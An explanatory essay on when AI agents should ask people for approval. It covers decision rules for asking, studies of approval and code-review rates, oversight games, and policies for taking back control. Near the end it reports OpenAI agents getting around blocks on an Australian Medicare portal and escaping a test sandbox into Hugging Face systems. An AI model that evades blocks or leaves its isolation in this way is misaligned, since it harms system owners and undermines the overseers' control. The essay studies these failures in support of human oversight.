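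Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans they were asked to approve, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users can more easily compare a plan with what they want, while judging a command takes technical knowledge and close reading. The difference in rejection rates suggests that people reject proposals more readily when those proposals concern their goals. But a rejected plan may have needed only a small change, and Anthropic doesn't report how many of the rejected or accepted plans were bad.

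Experienced users approve fewer actions individually. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study from February 2026, in which new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions. According to Blockchain News, that share rose above 40% by users' 750th session, while the share of turns in which they interrupted the agent rose from about 5% to 9%. Experienced users may instead watch the agent and step in when something looks wrong. But an interruption can come after the harmful step, and the number of interruptions doesn't show how many bad actions users missed.

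Programmers also have a later chance to refuse an agent's work. In many companies, a programmer submits a change as a *pull request*, and a colleague reviews it before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer. By April 2026 the company had labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

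| | Before the AI target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI system reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests had tripled, while the number of reviewers had grown by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved twice as many as before without comment.

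The share of pull requests that the company accepted fell only slightly, from 91% to 85%, so that figure alone would hardly have shown that people were checking much less of the work. Results from open-source projects are less consistent. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that people made with AI were closed without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations and found that people reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor.

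He and colleagues looked for signs that lighter review had let bad code through. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before. Within two weeks of an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but warn that these measures miss many defects, service failures and problems that make code harder to maintain. The AI-written code may have needed less checking, or the reviewers may have approved faults that nobody had found by the end of the study.

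## When is it better to let the system act without asking?

Every approval takes some of a person's time, whether she is reviewing code or a flour contract. Let c be the cost of one request to the principal, in the same units as her reward. Acting is still worth E[U] on average and stopping 0, but asking a principal who judges correctly is now worth E[max(U, 0)] − c. The system should therefore ask only if

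E[max(U, 0)] − c > max(E[U], 0).

In other words, the value of the veto has to be greater than c. Here is what the rule recommends when c is 0.1 and the possible rewards follow a bell curve:

| Mean of U | Standard deviation | Chance the action is bad | What asking adds, before its cost | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 7% | 0.06 | Act |
| −1 | 2 | 69% | 0.40 | Ask |
| −3 | 2 | 93% | 0.06 | Stop |
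| 30 | 20 | 7% | 0.59 | Ask |

If the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 2, acting is worth 3 and asking is worth 3.06 − 0.1 = 2.96, so the system should act. It will be wrong 7% of the time, but most of those mistakes are small. At this standard deviation, it should ask only when the mean is between about −2.5 and 2.5.

The last row multiplies all the rewards in the first row by ten. The action is just as likely to be good, but a mistake does ten times the damage, so the system should ask. A system that asks only when the probability that the action is good is below 90% would act in both cases.

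These figures are for a principal who never makes a mistake. With a mean of −1 and c = 0.1, asking is worthwhile only if she answers wrongly less than about 16.5% of the time.

### Estimating what a question is worth

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, applied the same rule to questions about what a user wants. Their system has a language model estimate how likely each possible goal is and simulate the answers to each candidate question. The system then calculates how much each question would improve the final decision. It asks the most valuable question if the improvement outweighs the burden of asking it, and otherwise acts.

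In one test, the system used yes-or-no questions to identify an animal, worth 1 point, or a patient's disease, worth 10. Dong and colleagues compared it with simpler methods, such as asking a fixed number of questions or asking until the model is confident enough. They tuned those methods separately for each cost.

| Cost per question | Value-of-information rule | Best tuned alternative |
|---|---|---|
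| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

Without any tuning, the rule outperformed the alternatives at the three lower penalties for asking. At the highest penalty, the best alternative was never to ask, which did better than the rule. With accurate estimates, the rule would do at least as well on average as acting at once, so the model probably overestimated how much its questions would help.

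Underestimating the value of a question is more dangerous than overestimating it, because the system then acts without asking, as the wrongly confident assistant did when it bought the expensive butter.

Dong and colleagues assign the same penalty to every question and acknowledge that real mental effort is harder to model. The tenth request in an hour probably burdens the owner more than the first. It may also make her later answers worse, since the testers in Anthropic's study refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. A system that took this into account would ask less about small matters to save her attention for large ones.

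### What the system learns from an answer

The rule includes only an answer's benefit to the current decision, but an answer can also improve later decisions. Suppose the action with mean 3 is a weekly order, and the owner's answer would apply to every later order. Asking then adds 0.06 every week for a single loss of 0.1, so it is worthwhile if the order will repeat even once.

However, the owner may correct a bad order without being asked. If she reliably does so after the first delivery, the assistant will know what she wants by the second week, whether or not it asked. Asking first would then save her only 0.06, the average loss from bad orders in the first week. That is less than the loss from asking, so the assistant should act and let her correct it. It should not do this for the action with mean −1, because trying that action for a week is worth 1.40 less on average than asking, before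 subtracting the loss from the question itself. All this assumes that she can drop a bad order after a week without further loss.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents an assistant that compares asking with acting. It keeps a short list of guesses about what the user wants, written in ordinary language and weighted by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates what would happen if it asked a question, and if it acted and the user corrected it.

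On household tasks where users had unstated preferences, the new assistant satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. An assistant trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. The new assistant also did slightly better than one that always asked. In a separate test with ambiguous factual questions, the new assistant often concluded that asking first would bring no benefit if the user could correct its answer afterwards.

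Ordinary reasoning models did not learn to make this trade-off just by thinking longer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that these models generally asked for less clarification as their reasoning effort increased. In all these tests, though, a language model played the user. A simulated user who always replies with a helpful correction makes acting first look better than it would with a user who is busy or misses the mistake.

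### Harm to other people

The rule also leaves out effects on everyone except the principal. Suppose an order of cheap flour has a mean value of 3 to the owner but a 1% chance of making a customer seriously ill, which we count as a loss of 500 to the customer. The average harm to the customer is 5, more than the owner's gain, but under the rule the system still orders without asking because U doesn't include the customer. Asking would help only if the owner knew and cared about the risk.

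Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, argues that regulators should reduce catastrophic risks to society by limiting how many actions an AI agent can take in a row without human involvement. The argument is that developers can find and remove actions that are harmful on their own, but nobody can be confident that a sequence of thousands or millions of optimised actions is safe. In the simplest version of the proposal, regulators would allow sequences of T actions once they knew that sequences of T − 1 actions carried very low risk.

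Regulators could apply such a limit without observing everything an agent affects, because they would only need to count its actions. But the proposal works only if developers have already removed actions that are harmful on their own. It would not stop the assistant from buying the flour, which takes a single order.

### When the person also chooses whether to check

So far the principal has considered every request. In *The Oversight Game*, she can choose not to. At each step, a trained system has an action ready and chooses whether to take it or ask first. At the same time, the principal chooses whether to trust the system or oversee it.

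| | She trusts | She oversees |
|---|---|---|
| The system acts | The action goes ahead | The action goes ahead |
| The system asks | The action goes ahead | She can replace the action or shut the system down |

In the model, the person can't stop the system once it decides to act. This assumption is meant to represent settings where intervening would be impossible or too expensive.

The main theorem is that if the system gains by acting instead of asking in some situation, the person does not lose. The proof requires a *potential*, a single function that tracks both players' interests. When only one player changes policy, the potential must change by exactly as much as that player's expected reward. So if the system gains 2 by acting instead of asking, the potential rises by 2. The person's expected reward is the potential plus a remainder that depends only on the system's policy. The theorem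 also assumes that this remainder doesn't fall when the system asks less, which means she gets no separate benefit from the asking itself. Her expected reward therefore rises by at least 2.

The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the system and the person the same reward. The theorem is then almost trivial, because anything that benefits one of them benefits the other. The reward in the paper's experiments combines a large penalty for unsafe actions with small penalties for asking and overseeing. Designers have to specify which actions are unsafe in each situation, so the method doesn't help a system find out what its principal wants. If the two players' expected rewards can differ by up to δ, the person is sure to gain only when the system gains more than 2δ.

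Sharing a reward doesn't guarantee that the person and the system will cooperate safely. If the person always trusts the system, asking takes effort and changes nothing, so the system does better by never asking. If the system never asks, the person likewise gains nothing by overseeing it. Neither can improve the result by changing policy alone, however large the penalty for accidents. The paper proves that if any safe pair of policies exists, there is one that uses the least oversight, and neither player can reduce their effort from there without making the pair unsafe. But the general theory of learning in such games guarantees only that the players will settle close to some stable pair, which may not be the safe one.

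The system and its overseer learned to cooperate in the experiments. In one, set in a version of Lavaland, the system's usual route ran through three patches of lava. The simulated overseer could recognise lava but didn't know where the system was going, and when she intervened she chose a safe move at random. The rate of unsafe moves fell from about 15% to zero, and both players ended up intervening on about 28% of steps.

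The other experiment used 144 scenarios in which an AI agent handled tasks such as trading or giving guests access to a smart lock for a user who had left out important details. One language model decided when to ask, and another played the user.

| | Risky steps | Safe steps |
|---|---|---|
| The system asked | 99.4% | 3.9% |
| The overseer checked | 99.8% | 2.7% |

These figures show that two models can learn to save checking for the steps that need it, but a person might not check as effectively. In the simulation, a risky step became safe whenever the system asked and the overseer checked, whereas most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command.

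### Taking control back after a run of errors

A system that has just made one mistake may be about to make more. A coding agent that misreads a failed test may edit the wrong file, and the confusing result can lead to another mistake at the next step. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) models delegation to a system whose errors cluster in this way.

In their model, either the person directs the work with AI help and chooses how carefully to check it, or the AI works alone. Errors occur at some basic rate, and each one raises the rate of further errors for a while. Careful checking weakens this effect. For example, if each error directly causes 0.7 more on average, a single error grows into an average cluster of 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.3 errors. If checking halves the effect to 0.35, the average cluster is about 1.5 errors.

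The policy sets the rate at which control changes hands based on the history of errors, the quality of the work, the time and who is in control, rather than switching after a fixed number of errors. In Yan and colleagues' simulated run, this rate rose after errors while the AI was working alone, so the person was likely to take over sooner. During quiet periods under human control, the policy reduced checking and became more likely to hand the work back to the AI. At a rate of two switches per hour, the person has only a 39% chance of getting control within 15 minutes, so Yan and colleagues say that critical incidents may need a separate, immediate override.

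Yan and colleagues found some evidence that errors cluster in real records. In 78 coding sessions that they had set aside for testing, the history of earlier errors improved predictions of when the next would occur. It also improved predictions of failures in 950 test runs by AI agents. They call this analysis exploratory, partly because the coding sessions contained only 52 errors and the labels were provisional. Better prediction also doesn't prove that one error causes the next, since an unusually hard task could cause several.

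They tested the switching policies only in simulations. These are the average scores after all costs, where higher is better:

| Policy | AI in control at the start | Person in control at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Learned switching, using the timing of past errors | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Learned switching without that timing | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| No switching | −98.1 | −96.0 |

Without information about when past errors occurred, a policy that started with the person in control and could switch later did worse than leaving her in control throughout.

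The best division of work also depended heavily on the assumptions. When the AI started in control, the person was in charge 46% of the time at the standard strength of clustering. This share fell to about 1% when Yan and colleagues halved that strength and rose to 74% when they increased it by half. When they raised the fixed cost of human control from 25% below its standard level to 25% above, the person's share fell from 76% to 14%. A company would need good estimates of both quantities before using such a policy. The simulation also assumed that checking reduces later errors and that the supervisor learns of every error in time.

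### Handing over one kind of decision

The rules above apply to one action at a time, but an owner may prefer to decide once that her assistant can handle all the salt orders. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) compares this kind of limited delegation with letting a system make every decision.

They prove that delegating everything requires near-perfect alignment. Suppose the owner could learn exactly what the assistant believes and wants. Under some technical conditions, she should be willing to let it make any possible decision only if it would share every preference she then had between two options. If she would still prefer local rye while it preferred imported rye, she would do better to make that choice herself.

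To delegate one kind of decision, the principal only has to expect better results on average from the decisions that are likely to come up. She can accept some misalignment if the system knows more than she does or if it has better options, which Herrmann and colleagues call greater *reach*. In one of their examples, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and initially the same values. Each gets a random box from those within their reach and decides whether to open it. An opened box pays one of the listed amounts, all equally likely, and an unopened box pays nothing.

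| Box | Possible payoffs | Average if opened | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6, 3, 9 | 2 | Both |
| 2 | −8, −4, 12 | 0 | Both |
| 3 | −10, 2, 3 | −1.67 | Both |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | Bob |
| 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | Bob |

Both leave box 3 closed. Alice makes 0.67 on average from her three boxes, while Bob makes 1.9 from his five. If Bob kept 1 for himself each time, Alice would still get 0.9 by delegating, so she should hire him even though he wants some of her money.

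Better knowledge doesn't always make up for different values. In another of their examples, a box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. Alice would open it every time and make 2 on average. Before deciding, Bob can rule out one of the two amounts that aren't in the box. If he shared her values, he would make her 2.33 on average. But he values opening the box either 4 more or 3 less than she does, with equal probability. He then makes her about 1.92 on average, so she should decide for herself.

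Alice can do this calculation because she knows how likely each kind of misalignment is. The bakery's owner might have to learn these probabilities by letting her assistant handle a few orders and checking the results. Herrmann and colleagues note that such trial and error is less suitable when a single mistake could do great damage.

They also warn that greater reach can make delegation much worse if it gives the system very bad options. An assistant with the owner's banking password can pay for flour, but it can also empty her account.

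### Acting only where permitted

All these rules assume that the system chooses only among actions it has permission to take. An assistant may be 99% sure that the owner would like a bigger oven, but its confidence doesn't authorise it to borrow money in her name. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) therefore treats authorisation separately from the system's beliefs about the user. The user's answer to a question can be valuable because it gives the system permission, even if the system learns nothing new about what they want.

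This assumption failed in June 2026, during an internal OpenAI test. An agent researching public spending on medicine broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agent found a way around blocks that were telling it "no". The agent reached non-public statistics and internal file names. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor. OpenAI also said its models "took actions we did not intend", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

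The portal belonged to the Australian government, so the person who set the task had no authority to let the agent past its blocks, and asking for her approval would not have made the action permissible. A rule that considered only how useful the statistics were to her could still have favoured getting them.

Yan and colleagues call permissions and the separation of computer systems the first line of defence, with human supervision covering what they miss. These barriers can fail too. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of an isolated test environment and into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (reported by ITPro).

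The two cases don't show how often ordinary AI products exceed their permissions. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the Medicare agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models, and OpenAI found the incident in a review of billions of test and training runs. Still, Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Even a very low rate of such behaviour can affect many people when agents run billions of times.

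No one noticed the Medicare breach in time to take back control, either. OpenAI's security team recorded it almost eight weeks after it happened. The company told the government on 10 September by emailing a public address, and apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). At that hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer agreed that the agency running Medicare might never have discovered the breach without the email.
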